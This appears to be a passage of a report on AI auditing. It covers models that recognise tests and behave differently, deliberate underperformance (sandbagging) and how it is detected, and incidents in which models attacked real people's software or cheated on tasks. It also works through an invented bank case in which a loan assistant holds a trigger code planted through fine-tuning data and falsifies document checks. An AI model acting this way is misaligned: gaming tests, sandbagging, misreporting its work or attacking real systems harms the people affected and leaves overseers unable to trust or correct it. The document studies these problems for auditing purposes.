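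Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, and this error is harder to correct because reweighting the results cannot account for situations the test left out. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. The transcripts of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents contain about 1,900 and 2,100 actions respectively, and the worst behaviour came late in both. Opus 4.7 worked on its permitted target for the first 1,800 actions, so a test that ended after 100 would have shown it working only on that target. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns to its tests.

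Training may widen the gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in use. Models learn much of their behaviour in simulated environments, where using a fake credit card number harms nobody. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and excused it on the grounds that the setting was not real, which was true. Anthropic suspects that such experience may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, including when they are working on real systems.

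## Models that behave differently when tested

An auditor has to infer how a model will act in ordinary use from how it behaves in a test. This inference may be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it does not. It suspects a test in a share *t* of test runs and a share *u* of real tasks. If the situations are otherwise alike:

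rate in use − rate in tests = (*t* − *u*) × (*b* − *a*)

A model might suspect it is being tested in 96 percent of tests and 10 percent of real tasks, and misbehave 1 percent of the time when suspicious and 5 percent otherwise. Tests would then show misbehaviour in about 1.2 percent of runs, but the rate in real tasks would be 4.6 percent. There would be no gap if suspicion did not affect the model's behaviour, however good it was at spotting tests, or if it was just as suspicious during real tasks.

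People use "test awareness" loosely for three different things, each of which needs its own evidence. A model may recognise a test without changing what it does, recognise a test and behave better, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI published the result on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

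A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. The 96 percent also doesn't show on its own that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work, because a model that wondered about tests during every task would score just as high. To find out whether a model can tell the two apart, researchers have to show it transcripts of both and compare its answers. A model that labels 96 of 100 tests as tests, but also labels 90 of 100 real tasks as tests, can barely tell them apart. If it mislabels only 10 of the real tasks, it can tell them apart very well.

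Models doing real work sometimes suspect that they are being tested. One commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* says this seems to happen when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it.

Researchers also distinguish between a model's ability to identify a test when asked and its tendency to think about tests unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both in four models, which they placed in the role of research assistant at an AI company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

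### Acting on the suspicion

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, testers can change what they tell it about the situation and keep the task the same. In November, peralice added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

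This was a quick experiment with one added line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to contain a loophole. Its cheating rate on tasks built as traps may therefore be low partly because it recognises the traps.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in real use. All six models handled these situations worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often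 stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because peralice's line also told the model what the benchmark measured. An agent that thinks it is being tested on hacking might ignore a warning it would obey in real work, and one that thinks it is being tested on honesty might be unusually honest. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will always look safer when it thinks it is being tested.

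To look for this effect in its models, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading their internal activity review each transcript from its automated audit. A judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit's favourable results.

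After Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during AISI's July test, both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

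In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise developers against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. In their simulated versions of the July test, Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

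### When the model knows who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be giving the instructions. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published an experiment on this, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Like the matched-input tests for bias, the experiment changes one detail of the input, in this case the user's identity.

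The researchers ran Claude in Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the account holder's email address in front of the model. They changed the address, the name of the working folder and a short memory file giving the user's name and background. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers as the first group;
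- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and athletes;
- invented members of the American public, as a baseline.

Claude got the same four kinds of task for each identity, with about 100 items of each kind. It had to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving very hard exam questions, graded an AI assistant's answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

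The average differences were small. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the exam questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. In the dilemmas, it was also 4 percentage points more likely to reason before giving its confidence. Chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. The unknown people with the same employers had a weaker effect in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

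Some individuals' identities had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points with the identity of Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they made up eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that employees of AI labs generally got more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. On the borderline requests, however, Claude refused the well-known AI figures about as often as anyone else, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's requests as suspicious. A famous evaluator might therefore see a model that doubts itself more than usual but is also more willing to help with risky requests.

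Zhong and colleagues then compared how confident 24 models from six families were with Askell and with ordinary users. Twenty-two were less confident with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. No model was significantly more confident with Askell.

It is unclear whether the models took a famous name as a sign of a test. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned a possible evaluation in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of trials, and showed there that it recognised the user in 0.84 percent. Most tasks were short questions, so the study cannot show how much a name would matter over hours of real work. Still, an auditor can easily repeat part of a test under an ordinary name and email address. It is also useful to include real people and companies, because a test with only invented ones cannot reveal how a model treats real ones.

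### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is mainly a problem for capability tests. If a model hides its skill at designing weapons, for example, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

A low score is poor evidence of sandbagging, since the model may lack the skill, misunderstand the question or refuse to answer. Testers need to show that the model can do better and that it is holding back. Occasionally, a score is low enough to show both. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing would produce about 50 correct answers, and would produce 30 or fewer in under one in a thousand attempts. A model that scored that low would probably know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But a more careful model could sandbag without scoring below chance, by answering as a weaker model would.

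In December 2025, AISI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a contest that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A red team of three or four people trained some models to underperform and left others harmless. A blue team of the same size then investigated the models without knowing which were which. To win outright, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every real sandbagger and at 50 percent or less for every harmless model. A referee also had to rate its evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

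The blue team could not reliably distinguish the sandbaggers from the harmless models. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a sandbagger imitated a weaker model well. Further training recovered the hidden ability much better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

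Proving that a model is sandbagging matters less if the auditor only wants to know how dangerous the model could be. Training it on the task before measuring its ability may remove any sandbagging. To do this, the auditor needs to be able to train the model and needs correct examples, which may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

The red team had trained its models to underperform, so the contest does not show that models do this by themselves. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI said in its Frontier AI Trends Report, published around the same time, that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but that there was not yet evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. That finding is now a year old, and developers have since released much more capable models.

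### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI researchers describe one way to do this in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. They take conversations that people had with a recent model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and have a new model continue from there. Because the requests are real, they lack the convenient coincidences that make an invented scenario look like a test.

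The method works less well for agents, because a tester has to imitate the files, websites and tools the agent would use. Replayed conversations may also contain the older model's replies, which are presented to the new model as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that tests which insert or edit a model's earlier replies could become invalid if the model recognises the tampering. Old conversations also contain only what people asked an older model to do, so they are a poor guide to situations that arise because the new model is more capable.

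OpenAI acknowledges that real conversations are private and that developers usually cannot share them with outside researchers. An outside auditor therefore often cannot see the most informative evidence, which only the company under examination has.

### Reading the reasoning and changing the signals

If a model writes that it is probably in a test, an auditor has good evidence that it suspects one, but the auditor learns much less if the model doesn't mention it. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 percent of its reasoning when the user was Askell, whereas the latest Claude and GPT models they tested did so less than 3 percent of the time. The newer models still behaved differently depending on the user.

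Models may also have less need to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which can leave the monitor less to read.

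Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. They find patterns of activity that accompany thoughts of tests or fake content, weaken those patterns and run the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes Anthropic's use of this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed a signal for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that recognising tests had improved its results.

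Another possible explanation is that a model less alert to suspicious content may also be worse at noticing when a user intends harm. Anthropic's later results for Mythos Preview are consistent with this. As summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing similar signals made the model more cooperative with people trying to misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with the signals suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

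*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even measures of test awareness based on a model's internal activity or written reasoning have to be checked against data from real use. A signal that seems to track a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not do so outside the laboratory. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk report the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes.

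### Watching models at work

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need some way to sample a model's behaviour outside tests, "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce, objects that having people evaluate random samples of interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

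Chiodo has the stronger case when the auditor wants to know how often a familiar problem occurs. A random sample of real tasks reflects how often each situation arises in use, and contains no staged scenario for the model to recognise. Random checks might also narrow the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, since a model that cannot tell which tasks someone will review has less reason to behave well only in tests.

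Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and serious failures. If an agent takes a disastrous action once in a million tasks, a random sample will probably miss it, and an auditor who does find it will be too late to prevent it. Auditors also cannot sample the public use of a model before its release, when their warning would be most useful.

Chiodo claims that test environments "cannot be trusted alone", which leaves room for both methods. An auditor could sample real work to measure how far test results are off for common behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and use staged tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred. But a correction based on everyday mistakes may be wrong for a rare catastrophe, and there is no record of real cases to check it against.

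## How an auditing firm carries out an audit

A company and the outside auditor it hires have to agree on which tests the auditor will run and on which system. The audit the company gets also depends on the kind of firm it hires.

### Who supplies audits

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 per company. It puts their gross value added (the value of their output minus what they bought to produce it) at about £1.01 billion in 2024. The count depends heavily on the definition, since the roadmap also mentions an estimate of 161 assurance firms based in the UK, and it describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. Its forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 would require growth of about 30 percent a year for eleven years,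 and the government that published it is trying to promote the industry.

The large accounting firms mostly examine controls, the rules and mechanisms that a company uses to prevent or catch problems, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a system. In July 2025, PwC UK launched a service that offers formal assurance over "relevant AI controls", which it distinguishes from its existing advisory work (PwC UK, 2025). PwC Australia says it assesses governance, the sourcing of data and the client's own monitoring and testing, among other things. *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*, in Scottish Financial News, reports that Deloitte and EY are developing similar services. KPMG says its service also monitors how agents behave (Bramwell, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). These are the firms' own descriptions, and they don't show how thorough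 the work is.

Specialist consultancies such as BABL AI, Holistic AI and ORCAA are more likely to examine a particular system, often for bias. Emre Kazim, a co-founder of Holistic AI, told Tech Monitor in 2021 that in some engagements the firm gave a presentation on good practice, while in others it investigated a client's data and algorithms in depth. Some clients wanted a system checked before they bought it. Another common product is the bias audit New York City requires for automated hiring tools. Gerchick (2025) collected 44 published reports covering 116 of these audits, and notes that even some auditors who have done them do not consider them complete evaluations of a tool.

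Certification and security firms have traditionally checked products and companies against published standards. The British Standards Institution tests algorithms, models and datasets, using an international standard to decide how to measure bias. Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessor, now also audits AI agents. The categories overlap. For example, Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells both certification of AI management and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems.

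Non-profit evaluators focus on frontier models. METR measures what AI agents can do and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for deception and for models that behave differently when they are being tested. Transluce investigates how models behave in different circumstances, as in its experiment with users' names. These organisations usually produce research reports or technical reviews.

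### Agreeing the scope and the criteria

Suppose a British bank has an assistant that reads applications for personal loans, recommends approval or refusal, and asks applicants for missing documents. The bank built it on a commercial language model and fine-tuned it on old case notes. A loan officer makes the final decision. The bank wants to know whether the assistant treats men and women fairly, whether anybody has planted something in it, and whether it breaks rules to get its work done. (The bank and all its figures are invented.)

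The bank first offers the auditor access to the model and a month to test it. The auditor asks to examine the whole product, including the system prompt, the assistant's tools and the loan officers. They agree to cover online applications for loans of up to £25,000, handled by version 4 of the assistant. They leave out mortgages. They also leave out how the underlying model was trained, because its supplier will not open its records to a customer's auditor.

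The auditing firm and its client agree in the contract what the auditor may see, who will receive the report and whether the auditor may widen the scope if it finds something worrying. This stage produces the signed contract and a page listing what the audit covers and excludes.

Frontier developers make similar deals. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The researchers recommend letting auditors adjust the scope as issues emerge. Several of these researchers work for organisations that would supply such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from a bigger market for audits, but also have first-hand experience of the contracts.

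The next job is to choose the criteria. For the loan assistant, the auditor proposes three and the bank accepts them:

- Changing an applicant's name from a man's to a woman's must not shift recommendations systematically in either direction.
- No phrase without financial meaning may change a recommendation, and the bank must know where all its fine-tuning data came from.
- The assistant must not falsify a record or mislead anyone in order to finish a task.

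The auditor bases the first measure on Britain's Equality Act and the others on the bank's own policies. If the bank had chosen the measures alone, it could have picked ones it already knew it would pass, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define them. Published standards can help, but practitioners disagree about how much. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. Some wanted standards because they make audits consistent and clarify what an auditor should cover, while others felt that in practice standards restrict the audit and its results.

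This stage produces a list of criteria, each with a test and a pass mark. The auditor and the bank sign the list before testing starts, so that neither can change a pass mark after seeing the results.

### Gathering the evidence

The auditor asks for the system prompt, the log of changes to it, the fine-tuning data, customers' complaints and a year of past decisions. It also interviews the people who built the assistant and those who use it.

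The bank's policy requires an officer to review every recommendation, but two officers say they rarely have time to read the file. The records support them, since officers overruled the assistant in 1 percent of cases and usually decided in less than 20 seconds. The low rate could also mean that the recommendations were good, but nobody can check a loan application in 20 seconds. The auditor concludes that it cannot count on the officers to correct the assistant's mistakes.

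In another interview, the contractor who prepared the fine-tuning data mentions that about a tenth of the case notes came from an outside loan broker. The bank did not know this, and the auditor marks it for follow-up. At the end of this stage, the auditor has a file of evidence and a list of things to test.

To test for bias, the auditor writes 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The assistant gives both versions the same recommendation in 1,930 pairs. In the other 70, it favours the man 52 times and the woman 18 times. McNemar's test gives (52 − 18 − 1)² ÷ 70 = 15.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The advantage for men is (52 − 18) ÷ 2,000, or 1.7 percentage points.

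None of those applications triggers strange behaviour, which is weak evidence that there is no backdoor. The auditor therefore follows the lead about the broker. It finds 120 of the broker's notes that contain the same reference code and end in approval, although many of the applicants had poor finances. It adds the code to 200 applications that the assistant had refused, and the assistant approves 184 of them. When the auditor instead adds a made-up code of the same length, the assistant approves 3. Without that second test, the bank could argue that any odd text might have changed the result.

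The experiment shows that the code works as a trigger, but not that anyone planted it. The broker may have added the notes on purpose, or the assistant may have learned that this broker's clients got loans. The bank needs to fix the problem either way, because anyone who knows the code can get a loan. Finding out who was responsible would require a separate investigation.

To test for rogue behaviour, the auditor builds a copy of the assistant's working environment. The assistant has to clear a queue of applications by five o'clock. One application has no payslip, and the assistant has a tool that marks documents as checked. The auditor varies the details across 300 scenarios. In 12 of them, the assistant marks the missing payslip as checked and moves on.

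The testing stage produces these results and a record of the exact version, prompts and settings, so that another auditor could repeat the work.

### Draft findings and the bank's reply

The auditor writes up each problem as a draft finding, which states the criterion, the evidence, how confident the auditor is and what harm could follow. It sends the drafts to the bank before reaching its final conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step for fairness, so that companies have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

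The bank accepts the finding about the reference code but disputes the payslip figure. It shows that in 4 of the 12 scenarios the payslip was in the file under a misleading name. The auditor checks, agrees and lowers the count to 8 in 300, or 2.7 percent. The assistant still fails because the criterion allowed no such cases.

The bank also asks the auditor to drop the finding about bias, arguing that a loan officer makes the final decision. The auditor refuses, citing the 20-second reviews, but prints the bank's objection next to the finding so that readers can judge the disagreement. This stage produces a corrected set of findings and a written reply to each.

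Correcting a fact and softening a conclusion can be hard to tell apart. For example, a client might argue that a scenario is unrealistic, which is partly a factual claim about how people use the system and partly an attempt to have a bad result thrown out. If the auditor keeps the drafts and records the reason for every change, a later reviewer can more easily see which objections had merit.

### Report, repair and retest

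The final report concludes that version 4 fails all three criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the recommendations. They would give the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. The bank's public summary leaves out the reference code because readers could use it to get a loan, but it must still state what the audit excluded. The auditor never examined how the supplier trained the underlying model, so the report gives no assurance that the model has no hidden objective.

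To repair the system, the bank then throws out the broker's notes and fine-tunes the original model again, removes names from applications before the assistant reads them, and takes away the tool for marking documents as checked.

The auditor can't repeat its first tests. With the names removed, the two applications in each old pair are identical, so the assistant would pass even if it still responded to other signs of an applicant's sex. The auditor writes new pairs that differ in subtler clues, such as membership of a women's or a men's football club. The assistant treats the two applications differently in 31 of 2,000 pairs, favouring the man in 17 and the woman in 14, a difference that chance easily explains. The reference code now changes 4 of 200 refusals, compared with 3 for a made-up code.

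The auditor also writes 300 new office scenarios, because the bank has seen the old ones and could have fixed the assistant's behaviour only in those. The assistant falsifies nothing in any of the new scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, this puts its failure rate in similar situations below about 1 percent. After the retest, the auditor issues a dated addendum to the report, which lists the findings the bank has resolved and identifies the repaired assistant as version 5.

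Some clients make repairs before the report comes out. ORCAA's report on the hiring company HireVue, for instance, describes the steps HireVue was taking in response to the findings. This gets problems fixed sooner, but the report should still record what the auditor originally found. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the system was sound from the start or needed extensive repairs.

### Certifying a process, attesting to controls and testing behaviour

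The loan audit combined a technical audit with a compliance audit, which clients can also buy separately. Groves and colleagues define a technical audit as one that measures a system's inputs and outputs, and a compliance audit as one that checks whether an organisation has completed certain processes or met legal requirements. The best-known certificates and reports are closer to compliance audits.

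ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two audit stages. In the first, which typically lasts one or two days, auditors review documents, meet the responsible staff and report any areas of concern. The second usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later, which gives the organisation time to make corrections. Auditors then test whether the management system works in practice.

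In a SOC 2 examination, licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems and report on them. They use criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the institute opened a consultation on a revised version in October 2026. Companies often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a supplier with their data.

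Neither procedure is designed to measure what a model does. The table shows what each might establish about the loan assistant.

| Type of examination | What the assessor looks at | A possible finding at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How the organisation manages its AI | A named manager reviews the assistant for bias twice a year |
| SOC 2 examination | Controls over information systems | Only authorised staff can change the assistant's instructions |
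| Behavioural testing | What the system produces and does | Changing a man's name to a woman's makes approval less likely |

The bank could have earned the certificate and a favourable SOC 2 report while the reference code was still getting people loans. The manager might have reviewed only overall approval rates, which would not have shown the code's effect, and the authorised staff might have fine-tuned the assistant on the broker's notes without knowing what was in them. On the other hand, a company that tests well but manages its system badly may break it with the next update and not notice.

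This is the reasoning behind an offering that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced in October 2026. AIUC is a startup that writes a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, and sells insurance for them. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent and a retest every quarter. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the partners' claim that the offering is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results. Desai runs Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to carry out these audits, which stands to profit from them.

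According to Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the other evidence and writes the detailed report. Schellman says the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires third parties to test for harmful outputs, including bias and deception, at least every three months.

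In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser regards the certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but points out several weaknesses. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which products, tools and data to submit. It also chooses its auditor. Some controls on safety and social impact call for judgement, and a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone. AIUC's several roles may also create a conflict of interest, although its founders argue that it would lose money on insurance if it certified bad agents.

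If the bank had submitted version 4, quarterly adversarial tests might well have caught the assistant falsifying payslip checks. They would probably have missed the reference code, because nobody would have had a reason to try it. The auditor in the example found the code by asking a contractor where the data came from.

### The HireVue dispute

HireVue sells video interviews and assessments to employers. In 2019, AI researchers called its use of facial analysis to evaluate candidates "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue hired ORCAA, the consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms for bias.

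On 12 January 2021, HireVue announced both that it was removing facial analysis from its new assessments and that ORCAA had finished its audit. HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

The audit covered much less of HireVue's product than that sentence suggests. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. It does not claim to cover assessments for experienced staff or ones customised for a single employer. HireVue told Fortune that only about 20 percent of its customers used automated scoring, and that people reviewed the videos for the rest (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021).

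HireVue had decided to start phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA did its work, as VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* points out. HireVue's *Industry leadership* describes the removal as a separate decision, based on the company's own research. ORCAA did hear concerns about the technology, including one person's worry that it might work differently for people who wear head or face coverings and send more of their applications to human review. But despite its timing, the announcement was not evidence that an auditor had approved facial analysis or that the audit had ended its use.

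Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit and of being more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection." HireVue replied that it had worked with ORCAA to choose "a representative use case" that overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021).

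HireVue's reply is partly reasonable. No auditor can examine every assessment that a company sells, and a typical one is a sensible place to start. If other assessments use similar questions and models, the findings provide some evidence about them too. But HireVue should have said that ORCAA had examined one typical product and explained why the results might apply to others. The quoted sentence left readers to assume that the auditors had looked at everything.

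Not all the critics blamed the auditors. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the bias-monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but objected to HireVue using it as marketing. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Fortune she was struck by the range of people ORCAA had consulted. A careful audit can therefore still mislead the public if the client decides how to publicise it.

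Another objection would have applied even if ORCAA had examined every product. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Tech Monitor that an audit can legitimise a harmful technology by drawing attention away from the assumptions behind it. In a bias audit, for instance, auditors might show that software scores men's and women's faces equally but never check whether a face reveals anything about how well someone would do the job.

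Desai warns that when major risks fall outside an audit's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. To guard against this, the loan auditor could add a contract clause requiring the bank to name the product, version and exclusions whenever it cites the report. Without such a clause, the bank's press office might announce that "independent auditors found our AI lending fair", and mortgage applicants would reasonably assume that the audit covered mortgages.

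### When a finding expires

Suppose the bank's supplier replaces the assistant's language model a month after the retest. The new model may respond differently to the football clubs, the reference code and the five o'clock deadline, so the auditor's good results no longer show how the assistant behaves. Someone would have to test it again to find out whether it has become better or worse.

The findings do not all expire at the same time:

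- The results on bias depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of people who apply.
- The repair to the reference code holds only while the bank keeps the broker's notes out of its fine-tuning data.
- The result of the office scenarios may lapse as soon as an engineer gives the assistant a new tool.
- The finding that officers barely read the files survives a change of model, but not necessarily a change in staffing.

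Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state in each finding the conditions it depends on, and that the finding automatically become void when a key condition no longer holds. They also recommend reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

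When tests follow a fixed timetable, a system that changes between them runs untested until the next one. If the change comes at a random point between quarterly tests, the average wait is about six and a half weeks, and the longest is three months. With annual audits, the average wait is six months. In six and a half weeks, a bank that handles 400 applications a day would process about 18,000 with an assistant that nobody had tested in its current form.

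The bank could avoid most of this by rerunning the automated tests before each new version goes live. The 2,000 pairs and 300 scenarios cost little to repeat once written, although the auditor should keep some of them secret and replace them from time to time. If the supplier allows it, the bank can stay on the old model until the results are in.

It is also better to agree in the contract on a list of changes that trigger a retest, because a bank that decided alone would have a reason to call every change minor. A new model clearly belongs on the list, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt hardly justifies a new audit.

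Buyers can check some of this themselves. Zeltser advises anyone shown an AIUC-1 certificate to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser also suggests asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

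## What auditors are allowed to see

The auditor of the imaginary bank found the reference code because the bank let it read the fine-tuning data and talk to a contractor. If the auditor had only been able to submit applications and read the recommendations, it would probably have found the bias against women but missed the code.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out a detailed case that auditors need more than a system's answers. They distinguish four main kinds of access:

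- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens.
- White-box access covers the weights and activations, and includes the ability to fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

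When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Some companies preferred this arrangement. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

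### What a system's answers can show

Black-box access is enough to find out whether a woman's name on an application lowers its score. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model, and the same test works on any system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong for models that recognise tests or change their answers depending on the name of the person asking.

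Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests often miss backdoors because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. These tests also can't separate a model from its filters. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor may not know whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

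Even a little internal information can save a lot of testing. Suppose a forbidden answer consists of three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 in turn. The chance of the whole answer is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. An auditor who sees only outputs would have to send the same prompt about 300,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the answer once. An auditor with grey-box access can calculate its probability from a single pass. The calculation covers only one wording of the answer to one prompt, so the auditor still has to know which prompt and wording to check.

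### Looking inside the model

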